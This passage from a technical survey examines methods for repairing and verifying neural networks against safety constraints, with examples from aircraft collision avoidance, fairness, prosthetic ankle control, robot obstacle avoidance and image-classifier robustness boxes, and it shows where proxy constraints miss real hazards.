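For this step to be safe, all corners of a linear piece must also have the same required advisory. Suppose the scores for "weak left", "clear of conflict" and a strong turn are 0, 10 and 4 at one corner, and 10, 0 and 4 at another. The network recommends the advisory with the lowest score, so both corners comply. Halfway between them the scores are 5, 5 and 4, and the network recommends the strong turn. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe choosing the advisory separately for each corner, so their proof, as described, does not cover pieces on which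 the preferred advisory changes. Those pieces would need a separate check.

Shrinking the region leaves hazards instead. A plane has no volume in five dimensions, just as a line has no area, so a randomly drawn encounter has zero probability of lying on one of the ten slices. The guarantee therefore covers almost none of the situations that property 8 describes, and the evidence of benefit in the rest of the box comes from tests. The 290 remaining violations are missed hazards under property 8, so the repaired network still violates the full property. The tests found no broken points, but this doesn't prove that none exist. Even with independent samples, a breakage rate of 1 in 1,800 would have a 5% chance of going unnoticed.

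The repair still had far fewer side effects than ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the network further on sampled points. Fine-tuning left 216 of the 5,466 other violations uncorrected, broke 650 points that had been correct, and had not finished after 78 minutes. A gentler version that trains only one layer corrected all 5,466 violations when that layer was either of the last two, and broke less than 1% of the correct points. But it misclassified 10 to 50 of the points sampled from the ten slices, depending on the layer, compared with only 3 for the original network.

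### A separate patch for each linear piece

Changing a layer's weights affects the output almost everywhere. REASSURE, the method in Fu and Li's *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021), leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small network that corrects one faulty linear piece.

On the faulty piece, the original network is a linear function f(x). REASSURE looks for a linear correction q(x) = c·x + d that brings f + q into the permitted polytope while keeping the largest correction as small as possible. A second component g(x) equals 1 on the piece and drops to 0 a short distance outside it. The method then adds

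max(0, q(x) + K·g(x) − K) − max(0, −q(x) + K·g(x) − K)

to the network's output, where K is at least as large as any correction. Where g is 1, this expression equals q(x). Where g is 0, it equals 0. The repaired network contains only ReLUs and has no jumps.

Finding q involves the product of the unknown slope c and the unknown input x. Listing the corners of the piece would remove x, but their number can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Fu and Li use linear programming duality instead. Write the piece as the set of x with A·x ≤ b, and suppose c·x must stay below some limit k throughout it. If there are multipliers λ ≥ 0 with Aᵀλ = c, then

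c·x = λ·(A·x) ≤ λ·b

so it is enough to require λ·b ≤ k. These conditions are linear in c and λ, and x no longer appears. Duality also ensures that suitable multipliers exist whenever the original condition holds, so this replacement is exact.

A correction always exists for a single piece, since q can cancel f and put any permitted value in its place, so REASSURE succeeds where a single-layer repair might fail. Its guarantee also covers the full volume of the piece rather than a slice. However, it requires the permitted outputs to form one polytope, so the translator has to resolve any "or" beforehand.

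Fu and Li compared the two methods on a HorizontalCAS network with three inputs. The property required "strong right" whenever an intruder was near and approaching from the left. They used separate software to list the 87 faulty pieces and their corners, so both methods repaired full three-dimensional regions. To measure side effects, they counted how many of 79 correct pieces became faulty under the mirror-image property for intruders on the right. The original network's accuracy was 97.9%.

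| Pieces repaired | REASSURE: accuracy | REASSURE: correct pieces broken | Decoupled network: accuracy | Decoupled network: correct pieces broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.1% | 0% | 89.6% | 4% |
| 20 | 98.1% | 0% | 83.1% | 8% |
| 50 | 98.1% | 0% | 83.8% | 8% |
| 87 | 97.8% | 0% | 85.6% | 0% |

Repairing all 87 pieces took REASSURE 2.5 seconds. The decoupled method took 26 seconds and spent nearly all of that time listing corners. REASSURE's main drawback is how much it enlarges the network. Each patch added 66 parameters on average, so 87 patches add about 5,700 to a network that had about 3,000. Decoupling doubles the number of parameters, however many pieces it repairs.

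The last row is also weak evidence of a problem with the property. REASSURE changes almost nothing outside the patched pieces, yet accuracy on the training data fell from 98.1% to 97.8% as the number of repaired pieces rose from 50 to 87. The most likely explanation is that some states in the patched pieces have a label other than "strong right" in the training data. If so, the violations there were false alarms, and the repair replaced correct advice with wrong advice. Without the repair, those false alarms would have taken some of an engineer's time but left the network's behavior unchanged.

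### Keeping the "or"

*Individual fairness* is a requirement in which the "or" is essential. Two applicants who differ only in a sensitive attribute such as gender must receive the same decision, but the decision may be yes or no. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, express this for a group of similar people by requiring the lowest output in the group to be at least 0, or the highest to be below 0. Their method, ProF, includes a variable Z for each group, which must be 0 or 1, and a large constant M:

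lowest output ≥ −M·(1 − Z)  and  highest output < M·Z

If Z is 1, the first condition requires every output to be at least 0 and the second has no effect. If Z is 0, the second condition applies and the first has no effect. The solver therefore chooses the decision for each group, whereas Sotoudeh and Thakur had to fix their advisories in advance. The drawback is that the problem becomes a mixed-integer program instead of a linear one.

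ProF first trains the earlier layers to give similar people similar internal values, but this training comes with no guarantee. It then encloses the values that reach the last layer in a polytope and uses duality to find the smallest change to that layer's weights that works for the whole polytope. A loose enclosure makes the repair larger than necessary. In Ma and colleagues' toy network, the total weight change would be 0.075 if the internal values were known exactly, compared with 0.098 using linear bounds and 0.129 using a simple box.

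The guarantee covers the people in the repair set and everyone defined as similar to them. For others, the evidence is empirical. Ma and colleagues report that ProF reduced unfairness by 95.93% on the full datasets and by 93.16% on the entire input space. The best competing method achieved 71.44% and 72.67%. (The paper's introduction gives its own two figures as averages, while the abstract gives them as maximums.)

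Another way to keep an "or" is to build it into the network before training, so that no repair is needed. *ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) does this for outputs that must lie in a union of polytopes, which may depend on the input. The positions outside an octagonal hazard zone form such a union. An ordinary network first computes an output. If that output is not permitted, a classifier estimates which polytope is nearest, and an optimisation step moves the output to the closest point in that polytope. If the classifier picks the wrong polytope, the correction is larger than necessary, but the output is still permitted.

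This guarantee holds for any weights, as long as at least one polytope contains a permitted output. Extending it over time requires a *control-invariant set*, a set of states in which every state has an action that keeps the system in the set. Chung and Kousik assume that such a set is available and that the system's motion is piecewise linear. They can then calculate which actions keep the next state in the set, and those actions again form a union of polytopes.

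The test system was a double integrator, a point whose acceleration the controller sets. The network had to imitate a given control rule without leaving a non-convex safe set. Training without the constraint gave an imitation error of 0.000008 but many violations. An earlier repair method by the same researchers removed the violations but raised the error to 0.8. ShardNet also had no violations, with an error of 0.3. Some error is unavoidable because the rule itself is sometimes unsafe.

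In a harder version, a second neural network defined the safe set, which consisted of thousands of polytopes. When a verifier had confirmed that the set was control-invariant, all 3,000 simulated trajectories stayed safe. On an unverified set with about 13,000 polytopes, 0.667% of trajectories violated the safety constraint. ShardNet also requires extra computation at run time, because every decision the controller makes includes an optimisation step.

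### Repairs that cover later steps

A fault can originate several decisions before it appears. If a car can no longer brake in time, a repair has to change what the car did earlier. A constraint on single outputs can't express this unless someone already knows which states make a crash unavoidable.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) derives the constraints from a failed closed-loop check. Its method, ReachECO, applies to controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of boxes and assign one fixed action to each. ReachECO follows an over-approximation of the reachable states forwards in time. If that set includes an unsafe state, it searches for other actions that would keep the system safe. If it finds none, it goes back one step and searches for a plan that is safe for one step longer. Different faults may require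 different actions in the same box, so a final solver looks for a single assignment of actions that satisfies every constraint and stays close to the original controller.

The unknowns are actions from a finite list, not weights, so this step does not need linear constraints, but it does restrict the type of controller. If ReachECO succeeds, no trajectory from the starting set reaches an unsafe state within the checked number of steps. If the set of reachable states stops growing, this guarantee holds for any number of steps. The guarantee also covers the continuous motion, provided the over-approximation is sound. A failure is less informative, because it may come from the over-approximation or from the limited list of actions.

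On a cruise-control task, ReachECO repaired all five controllers and certified them for unlimited time. It took about 2 seconds when the researchers supplied the set of states in which a crash is unavoidable, and 19 seconds when it had to find that set itself. With the set supplied, it changed about 8% of the controller's behaviour. Repeated fine-tuning and checking also produced a certificate for the same type of controller, but took 25 seconds and changed 97% of its behaviour.

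Kresse and colleagues also used REASSURE to patch Teuber and colleagues' unsafe cruise-control network. The patch changed only 1.2% of the network's behaviour, but the verifier did not support the patched network's structure, so it could not certify the network. A repair can therefore meet every constraint used to produce it and still leave the engineer without a proof that the final system is safe.

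ReachECO took between 15 minutes and just over an hour to repair each of three spacecraft-docking controllers. The largest docking repair changed 3,309 boxes, less than 0.001% of the total. In a car-steering task, 1,000 simulated runs of the original controller showed no fault, but the reachable set touched an unsafe region at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 boxes in 42 seconds, and the controller then passed. Kresse and colleagues leave open whether the fault was a rare event or a false alarm. When the change is this small, repairing the controller may take less work than finding out. All three systems have few dimensions, and the search requires a lot of computation when a fault develops over many steps.

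Another approach is to repair the proof of safety rather than the controller. A *barrier certificate* is a function B of the system's state that is at most 0 at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state. For some constant λ between 0 and 1, it must also satisfy

B(next state) ≤ λ·B(current state)

in every safe state. A system that starts with B at or below 0 then stays there and never becomes unsafe. If a new obstacle appears after deployment, B may be too low at the obstacle and the proof no longer holds.

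Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, restore the certificate only in a box around the new obstacle. They represent B as a neural network and change only the weights w of its last layer. The earlier layers, which compute φ, stay fixed, so B(x) = w·φ(x). At any given state, all three conditions are linear in w, even if the system's dynamics are nonlinear.

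Lv and colleagues check the conditions on a grid with a safety margin, because the motion is curved and checking the corners of linear pieces would not cover the states in between. Suppose a condition has the form g(x) ≤ 0, and g changes by at most L (its Lipschitz constant) per unit of distance. If every state is within η of a grid point, then requiring g ≤ −L·η at the grid points ensures g ≤ 0 everywhere. With L = 2 and η = 0.01, the margin is 0.02. Halving the spacing halves the margin, but in n dimensions it requires 2ⁿ times as many grid points. If L is correct, the linear program can't accept an invalid certificate, though it may reject a valid one.

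If the linear program has no solution, the method adjusts the controller near the obstacle and tries again. As a last resort, it retrains both the controller and the certificate there. A final check covers the transitions into and out of the repaired box. If the method succeeds, it guarantees safety for unlimited time, assuming the motion model is right and the sensors have located the obstacle correctly.

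In all four test systems, the linear program alone was not enough for the first new obstacle. Two systems needed an adjusted controller and took 50 and 68 seconds in total. The other two needed local retraining and took 322 and 932 seconds. Most later obstacles needed only the linear program because the method could start from the certificate it had just repaired. These repairs took about 11 to 86 seconds each. Lv and colleagues report an average speed-up of 17.3 times over full retraining, but full retraining succeeded within the time limit in only three cases, where the speed-ups were about 22, 26 and 3.5 times. After five obstacles, the controllers' average reward was 16.2% lower than that of the original controllers.

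The outcome also depended on the size of the repaired box. For two of the systems, a box 40% smaller than the default left too little room for any repair. A box 20% larger required changes to the controller, and one 40% larger required retraining.

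## Robots: limits on a prosthesis and distance from obstacles

A powered lower-leg prosthesis has a motor at the ankle and a controller that chooses the ankle's angle many times a second. In *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*, Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023) trained a network to choose this angle and then repaired it with linear constraints. They report that earlier methods for repairing a network to satisfy a stated property had been tried only on models, never on a physical device.

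The network receives the ten most recent readings of the thigh and shin's angles and angular velocities, and outputs a target ankle angle for the motor. It has three hidden layers of 32 ReLU neurons. The training data came from one healthy person walking without a prosthesis, recorded 100 times a second.

### Three concerns and their stand-ins

Majd and colleagues wrote one constraint for each of three concerns. The last column gives a hazard that each constraint would miss.

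| Human concern | Proxy constraint | Example of a missed hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of balance, damage to the device | The commanded ankle angle stays between −14 and 24 degrees | A permitted angle at the wrong moment in the stride |
| Abrupt motion | The command changes by at most 2 from one step to the next | A command that goes up 2 and down 2 in turn |
| Harm to the joints | If the femur angle is between −2 and −0.5 degrees, the ankle angle is not between 1 and 3 | A large force at a permitted angle |

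The angle limits also protect the mechanism, which can be damaged if it reaches its hard stops. Either the motor or the wearer can push it that far, and Majd and colleagues want the limits to hold in both cases. But the constraint applies only to the network's output, which is the motor's target angle, so it is still met if the wearer's weight forces the ankle further.

The limit on abrupt motion is |α(t) − α(t−1)| ≤ 2, where α is the commanded angle. It compares two successive outputs, so Majd and colleagues added the last ten commands to the network's inputs. The limit then relates one output to one input and is linear.

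Its units are wrong. The main text gives the limit in degrees per second and the supplement once gives it in radians per second, but the formula limits the change per step. If the controller runs at the 100 Hz of the training data, the possible readings differ by a factor of up to 100:

| Reading of "2" | Largest change per step | Time to cross the range from −14 to 24 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees per second | 0.02 degrees | 19 s |
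| Radians per second | 1.15 degrees | 0.33 s |
| Degrees per step | 2 degrees | 0.19 s |

A stride takes about a second, so nobody could walk normally on an ankle limited to 2 degrees per second. The formula as written limits the ankle to 2 degrees per time step, or 200 degrees per second. A solver can't catch this kind of mistake because the query contains the number 2 without its units.

Even with the right units, the limit allows the command to alternately rise and fall by 2 degrees, which would shake the ankle 50 times a second. A limit on |α(t) − 2α(t−1) + α(t−2)| would prevent this. This second limit is also linear, and the earlier commands are already among the inputs.

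The third constraint is for cases where a doctor or prosthetist finds that certain joint positions are harmful, for instance because they raise the risk of osteoarthritis. The rectangle of angles is only an example, and Majd and colleagues give no clinical basis for its numbers. The constraint also allows the command to jump from 1 degree to 3 degrees in a single step, but the real ankle would have to pass through the forbidden range to get there.

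### What the repair guarantees

The repair changes the weights of one layer, using a list of recorded inputs. Each ReLU from that layer onwards gets a 0-or-1 switch for each input, so repairing the last hidden layer with 150 inputs takes 4,800 switches. The solver minimises the squared error on the training targets plus the largest change to any weight. The result is an ordinary network without jumps, unlike the decoupled networks of Sotoudeh and Thakur. The solver found no solution for the rate limit or the rectangle when only the output layer could change.

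Majd and colleagues used 150 samples for each repair and kept 2,000 others for testing. Below, "repaired" is the share of test-set violations that the repair removed, and "new" is the share of test samples that were safe before the repair and violated the constraint afterwards. All figures are averages over 50 runs.

| Constraint | Solver: repaired | Solver: new | Fine-tuning: repaired | Fine-tuning: new | Retraining: repaired | Retraining: new |
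|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle angle | 99% | 0.09% | 97% | 0.95% | 98% | 0.65% |
| Change per step | 98% | 0.19% | 88% | 2.47% | 98% | 0.28% |
| Forbidden rectangle | 93% | 0.11% | 72% | 0.27% | 76% | 0.12% |

Retraining from scratch did almost as well on the first two constraints, so the solver's clearest advantage is on the rectangle, the only constraint with an "or". REASSURE, the patching method, could not handle the rectangle. On the rate limit, it corrected only 19% of the violations and introduced new ones in 85% of cases. The 99% in the first row is probably for a stricter 10-degree limit that Majd and colleagues used in simulation, not the range in the walking test.

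The guarantee covers only the repair samples. The evidence for other inputs is the test set, where 7% of the rectangle violations remained. The rates of new violations were small, but even 0.1% would mean one every ten seconds for a controller that issues 100 commands a second.

In the walking test, the same healthy person wore a carbon-fibre frame that allows someone with an intact leg to walk on a prosthetic ankle. The frame's weight and position made the person's steps slower and less symmetrical than in the training data, which made the test harder. Over ten minutes, the commands stayed within the angle and rate limits. Majd and colleagues did not test the rectangle on the device. They also did not report measurements of balance, comfort or joint load, so the walk is evidence that the proxy constraints held, but it provides little evidence about the concerns those constraints were meant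 to address.

*Certifiably-correct Control Policies for Safe Learning and Adaptation in Assistive Robotics* (Majd, Clark and colleagues, 2023), a workshop version of the work, extends the guarantee by alternating repair with verification. A sound verifier searches a box around each sample for violations, and the next repair includes any it finds. For the angle limit, all boxes of radius 0.5 were safe after one round. For radius 1, 88% were safe after two rounds and all were safe after three. The process gives a guarantee only if it ends, and the guarantee covers only the boxes. The process may also be slow for larger networks, since a single repair of a network with 256 neurons per layer used the full ten hours the researchers allowed.

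### Constraining a prediction instead of a command

Harm to a joint depends on force as well as angle. In a follow-up paper, *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models*, Majd, Clark and colleagues (2024) therefore constrained the pressure under the heel. The controller does not output pressure, so they trained a second network to predict it from the sensor readings and the planned ankle angles. They required the predicted pressure at four heel sensors to stay below 50 N/cm² over the next 30 steps.

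This constraint can be nonlinear, and the repair can change every layer. The repair uses gradient descent with a penalty for violations instead of a solver. The penalty grows each round until every repair sample meets the constraint.

The new proxy is closer to the human concern, but it depends on the accuracy of the prediction. If the model predicts 45 N/cm² and the true pressure is 55, a hazardous pressure passes as safe under the repair. Lowering the limit by the largest possible prediction error would prevent this, but learned models rarely have a proven error bound.

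On test data, the repair corrected 99% of the pressure violations when the controller could read the pressure sensors and 100% when it could not. But it also raised the controller's error on samples that were already safe, by 2% with the sensors and 30% without them. In walking tests, again with a single person, the pressure stayed below the limit both with and without the sensors.

A separate repair limited the change between successive ankle angles to 5. The unit is again given as degrees per second, although the formula applies to each step. The constraint compares successive angles within one forecast, but the device uses only the first angle of each forecast before computing a new forecast. Two successive commands therefore come from different forecasts, and the constraint does not directly limit the difference between them. Majd and colleagues report that this difference stayed within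 the limit during the walk.

Another test used a simulated robot that drives to different rooms in a hospital. The controller was trained on 60 demonstrations, and the collision model on three hours of random driving. The repair raised the share of 200 test runs that reached their goal from 68.7% to 98.1%, and the share of safe samples from 74.4% to 97.8%. Two reinforcement learning methods with safety constraints, trained for 18 to 30 hours, reached the goal slightly less often, in 90% to 97% of runs, but at most 0.6% of their samples were unsafe, compared with 2.2% for the repaired controller.

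A sample counted as unsafe if a range reading fell below 0.3 metres, which is another proxy. The robot used ten range readings. If these were spread evenly around it, neighbouring beams would be 19 cm apart at 0.3 metres, and a table leg could fit between them.

Majd and colleagues also varied the accuracy of the collision model. At least 94% of samples stayed safe at every accuracy they tried, but the robot reached fewer than 90% of its goals when the model was less than 96% accurate. In this task, a worse model apparently led mostly to false alarms, which turned the robot away from paths it could have used.

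### A disc in the way

When a planner knows where an obstacle is, it can use geometry in place of a learned model. Suppose a robot is at the origin and must stay out of a disc of radius 1 centred at (5, 0). The exact constraint is

g(x, y) = (x − 5)² + y² − 1 ≥ 0

At the origin, g is 24 and its slope is −10 in the x direction and 0 in the y direction, so the linearized constraint is 24 − 10x ≥ 0, or x ≤ 2.4. Drawing the tangent at the disc's nearest point, (4, 0), instead gives x ≤ 4. Both versions are safe because g is convex and the robot must stay outside the disc.

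Both also forbid much of the free space. The point (5, 3) is two metres from the edge of the disc, and (10, 0) is a safe destination behind it, but neither satisfies x ≤ 4. If the robot repeatedly moves up to its limit and linearizes again, the loss from squaring the distance disappears. Each round changes the distance to the centre from d to (d + 1/d)/2, so the limit moves from 2.4 to 3.51, 3.92 and then almost exactly 4. The robot is then stuck in front of the disc, because all these lines are vertical and moving sideways brings it no closer to the goal.

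When the robot is off the axis, at (3, 2), the tangent at the nearest point of the disc is tilted. The constraint becomes y ≥ x − 3.59, which allows positions above the disc, such as (5, 1.5). A multi-step planner uses a different tangent for each step, based on where its previous plan put the robot at that time. If the previous plan passed above the disc, the tangents keep the new plan above it too, even if the route below is shorter.

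*Integrating Planning and Predictive Control Using the Path Feasibility Governor* (2025) calls linearizing obstacles around a reference path a common ad-hoc approach. In its own design, a separate path planner chooses which side of an obstacle to pass, so the controller solves only a convex problem. Such a planner is still needed when the constraints are exact. In *MPC-based motion planning for non-holonomic systems in non-convex domains* (2025), a tracking controller that was given only the target position drove the robot up to an obstacle and stayed there, although the robot had started out facing a way around it.

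### Obstacles between two checks

Most planners apply the obstacle constraint only at discrete times. If a drone flies at 10 metres per second and is checked every 0.1 seconds, the checked positions are one metre apart. Suppose it flies towards a pole that is 60 cm wide, including the planner's allowance for the drone's size. One checked position can be 50 cm before the pole's centre and the next 50 cm beyond it. Both positions are 20 cm clear of the pole, and each satisfies the tangent constraint on its own side, even though the path between them passes through the pole.

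Making the obstacle larger prevents this. If the checked positions are at most s apart and the path between them is straight, a disc of radius r is safe when every checked position is at least

√(r² + s²/4)

from its centre. For the pole, this is 58 cm instead of 30. For a round building with a radius of 10 metres, it adds only about 1 cm, so the thin obstacle needs by far the larger margin. A linear alternative is to require both ends of each segment to satisfy the *same* tangent. The whole straight segment then satisfies it, and the jump across the pole is forbidden. If the path curves between the checks, either method needs a further margin.

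*OpenSCvx* (Hayner, Norris and colleagues, 2026), a software package for planning trajectories, handles the time between checks differently. It adds a variable that accumulates the square of the violation along the path. The variable grows while the vehicle is inside an obstacle and stays constant otherwise. If it has not grown by the end of a segment, the vehicle spent no time inside an obstacle during that segment.

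Requiring exactly zero growth breaks a regularity condition the optimisation method relies on, so Hayner and colleagues allow a small tolerance for each segment. This permits small violations, which can be deeper if they are shorter. With a tolerance of 0.0001 and distances in metres, a vehicle could be 3 cm inside an obstacle for a tenth of a second. Enlarging the obstacle slightly would compensate for this too.

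With this technique, a planner can check very few positions. Manuals and papers in this area often write the requirement in Signal Temporal Logic, which Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe as a popular way to specify how real-valued signals behave over time intervals, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-time Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) used only six time points to plan a seven-second flight that must always avoid two obstacles, and the vehicle stayed clear throughout. *Sequential Convex Programming with Filtering-Based Warm-Starting for Continuous-Time Multiagent Quadrotor Trajectory Optimization* (2025) applies the same idea to several quadrotors that must avoid each other.

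### Linearized and exact constraints compared

Many robot controllers use a *control barrier function*, which works like a barrier certificate with the sign reversed. Let h be positive outside the obstacle and negative inside it. At each step, the controller must choose an action that satisfies

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(current state)

for some γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.4, the robot may use up at most 40% of its remaining margin in one step, so it slows down or turns before it reaches the obstacle.

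*Iterative Convex Optimization for Model Predictive Control* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) compared an exact version of this constraint with a linearized one. The robot steers and accelerates like a simple vehicle and has to avoid a disc of radius 1. The linearized controller uses the tangent to the disc at the point nearest the robot, linearizes the robot's motion, and repeats both steps until the plan stops changing. Each controller had to compute one plan from each of 1,000 random safe states. The figures below are for γ = 0.4 and the stricter of two forms of the barrier constraint.

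| Steps planned ahead | Exact: no plan found | Linearized: no plan found | Exact: average time | Linearized: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.8% | 6.3% | 3.7 s | 0.14 s |
| 8 | 27.5% | 8.0% | 23.9 s | 0.10 s |
| 16 | 16.4% | 10.9% | 29.0 s | 0.13 s |
| 24 | 14.4% | 10.2% | 29.9 s | 0.14 s |

The linearized controller failed more often than the exact one only for the shortest plans, and only in 5 more cases out of 1,000, although the tangent removes free space and so should make plans harder to find. For longer plans, the exact controller failed more often. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to its solver, which has stricter criteria for accepting a solution. A solver can therefore fail to find a plan even when one exists, and the failure counts depend on the solvers as well as the constraints. The linearized controller's advantage in speed is much clearer, although on average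 it still took slightly longer than the 0.1 seconds between the robot's decisions.

To avoid failures, Liu and colleagues also multiplied the right-hand side of the linearized controller's formula above by a factor that the solver could choose, subject to a penalty. The factor could be negative, which would permit a position beyond the tangent and possibly inside the disc. An extended version, *Learning-Enabled Iterative Convex Optimization for Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), puts bounds on the factor. This restores the guarantee, but the controller may fail to find a plan more often.

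An exact constraint can also perform badly on a real robot. *Robust Integrated Planning and Control for Quadrotors in Dynamic Environments* (2026) imposed a nonlinear barrier constraint on a quadrotor. In simulation, the quadrotor oscillated more and more as it approached an obstacle, and its controls repeatedly hit their limits. All hardware trials of this version failed. Replacing the constraint with a penalty gave smooth flights and slightly more clearance from fixed obstacles in simulation (0.87 metres, up from 0.85). But a penalty only discourages violations, so the formula no longer guarantees safety.

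Linearizing the robot's *motion* introduces errors in its predicted position, and an error in either direction can put the robot closer to some obstacle. A tangent to an obstacle does not have this problem. Suppose a vehicle travels at 10 metres per second and its heading differs by 0.2 radians from the one used for the linearization. By the tangent error formula, M·d²/2, the predicted position can be wrong by up to 20 cm after one second. The vehicle may therefore hit an obstacle even if every predicted position is outside it.

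*DRCC-LPVMPC* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for a one-fifth-scale car that linearizes the motion around its previous plan so that it can use a fast solver. In real-world tests, the car failed to avoid obstacles until Fang and colleagues added a safety margin, which they based on recorded differences between the car's measured and predicted states. In simulation, the controller with the margin also kept a safer distance from obstacles than one using the full nonlinear model.

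*A Predictive and Sampled-Data Barrier Method for Safe and Efficient Quadrotor Control* (2025) also warns that linearization inside a predictive controller can lose the safety guarantee. Its method uses barrier constraints that are linear in the control input and hold throughout the interval between one control decision and the next.

The tangent is safe only if the obstacle is convex. Suppose a robot at the origin faces a U-shaped wall whose two ends are at (1, 1) and (1.2, −1). The nearest point is (1, 1), and the tangent there permits every position with x + y ≤ 2. The other end of the wall satisfies this inequality, so the planner would treat part of the wall as free space. Splitting the wall into convex pieces, each with its own tangent, avoids the error.

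Liu and colleagues' extended version also covers irregular obstacles whose boundaries have no known formula. A network trained on a map of the area predicts the nearest point on each obstacle from the robot's position, and the controller draws its line through that point. If the predicted point is too far from the robot, the line may cut through the obstacle. The solver would still satisfy the linear constraint exactly, so any safety guarantee would depend on how accurately the network locates the boundary.

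## Images and text: using a box of numbers to stand for the same meaning

A planner may draw the wrong line around an obstacle, but at least the obstacle has a shape that someone can measure. No formula describes which images show a pedestrian. Most work on verifying image classifiers therefore starts from an image that a person has already labelled, and requires the network to give the same label to every image that looks the same. The usual proxy constraint replaces "looks the same" with a limit on each pixel. If x is the labelled image, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the network must give its label to every image x′ for which

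xᵢ − ε ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ xᵢ + ε  for every pixel i

These inequalities are already linear and describe a box, so the solver can use the input region unchanged. A handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels has 1,568 of them, and the output condition is nine comparisons between the correct digit's score and each other digit's score. The value of a proof depends on how well the box matches the set of images that look like x.

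### What a pixel box leaves out and what it lets in

Here is one row of pixels across a white stroke, before and after the image moves one pixel to the right:

0  0  1  1  0  0
0  0  0  1  1  0

Nobody would read the digit differently after the shift, but two pixels have changed by 1, the largest change possible, so no box with ε below 1 contains the shifted image. If the software blends neighbouring pixels, a shift by a fraction s of a pixel changes the brightness at a sharp edge by s, so a box with ε = 0.05 allows a shift of up to one twentieth of a pixel. A rotation moves a point by its distance from the centre times the angle in radians, so for a sharp edge 10 pixels from the centre, the same box allows a rotation of up to about 0.3 degrees.

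The box also contains images that look different. A pedestrian in dark clothes at night might be only 10 of 255 brightness levels lighter than the road behind, a difference of 0.04. A box with ε = 0.05 around an image of the empty road therefore includes the same image with the pedestrian added. A network that labels both images "clear road" satisfies the proxy despite missing the pedestrian, while one that detects the pedestrian violates the proxy, and the solver reports a false alarm.

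A larger ε cannot solve the problem with shifts. The image halfway between any two images differs from each by at most 0.5 per pixel, so at ε = 0.5 it lies in both boxes. If the two images have different labels, the network would have to give the halfway image both labels. A box that includes a one-pixel shift of a sharp edge needs ε = 1, but the property is already impossible to satisfy at ε = 0.5.

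### People's labels inside a certified box

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested how often a box contains an image that people would label differently. They used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, because it was the only vision dataset on which anyone had trained networks to resist large pixel changes. For each of 100 test images, a program tried small rotations and shifts to find the most similar image of another digit, then used that image to alter the original within the box. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand, in an editor that enforced the limit on each pixel.

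Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. The researchers counted a label as changed only if at least 70% of the people chose the same new digit.

| Method | Label changed, ε = 0.3 | Label changed, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 21% | 37% |
| By hand | 26% | 88% |

All the people gave the same label to 98 of 100 unaltered digits. The percentages in the table are minimums, because a box may contain a relabelled image that neither method found. They describe deliberate changes, so they do not estimate how often random noise would alter a digit.

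One of the networks came with a proof that it classifies 87% of the test images correctly under any change within ε = 0.4. It kept the original label on 96% of the program's 100 altered images, but its label matched the people's on only 63%. (The paper's introduction gives 60%.) On the images altered by hand, its label matched theirs 12% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the proof is mathematically correct. The network gives the same label to every image in a certified box, including images that now show another digit.

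A network with no special training did better on these images than five networks trained or designed to resist pixel changes. Among the program's images at ε = 0.4 for which people had changed their label, it agreed with people on 51%, while the other five agreed on 8% to 27%.

The values of ε for photographs are much smaller, but the same problem arises. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which a change of at most 16/255 per pixel made a cat look like a shower curtain, and other work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about small colour images. Some researchers had tried to train networks to ignore changes of 32/255 on such images.

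A better measure of distance would help, but a perfect one is as hard to find as a perfect classifier. A perfect measure would always place two images of the same digit closer together than two images of different digits. With it, anyone could label a new image without the network by comparing the image with one example of each digit.

### The small box as a necessary condition

People who use pixel boxes can reply that they never meant the box as the whole requirement. Tramèr and colleagues describe it as a relaxation of a broader definition, which covers any input that fools the network but is hard to work with because it depends on human judgement. If ε is small enough, every image in the box looks the same to a person as the original. A network that treats all look-alikes the same will then pass the box test, so a network that fails it has a real fault. Like the small square in the warehouse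 cart example, such a box can miss hazards but cannot raise false alarms.

This is a good defence of the box as a test, but it holds only if someone has checked that ε is small enough for the images in question. The dark pedestrian example shows that even 0.05 can be too large. The defence also gives little support for using a successful proof as evidence that a network is reliable, because small boxes contain almost none of the images the network will process.

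*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2023) measures how little these boxes contain. In its example, the training image closest to a test image of the digit 1 differs from it by 0.5294 in at least one pixel. The network misclassifies another image, 0.2 away from that training image, as an 8. A provable box around the training image must therefore have ε below 0.2, far too small to reach the test image. The largest ε for digits in the 2021 verification competition was 0.05. According to Geng and colleagues, boxes around all the training images cover 0% of the test images. A proof for a new image therefore needs a new query, and whoever writes it must already know the correct label.

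Training a network to satisfy the condition can also make it less sensitive to changes that matter. Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks against pixel changes of increasing size and tested them on the altered digits. Even the networks trained with ε below 0.1 matched people's labels less often than the network without this training did. The altered digits lay well outside those small boxes, so training for a constraint that looked harmless had made the networks less sensitive to larger, meaningful changes.

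### Making the shift or the angle an input

For shifts and rotations, the translator can avoid pixel limits by treating the amount of movement as the unknown. When the stroke in the earlier row moves right by s, with s between 0 and 1, its pixels become

0  0  1 − s  1  s  0

Each value is a linear function of s, so this description is exact. A box with separate limits for each pixel would let the third and fifth pixels both be 0, which makes the stroke thinner, or both be 1, which makes it thicker. Keeping s in the constraints rules out these two cases.

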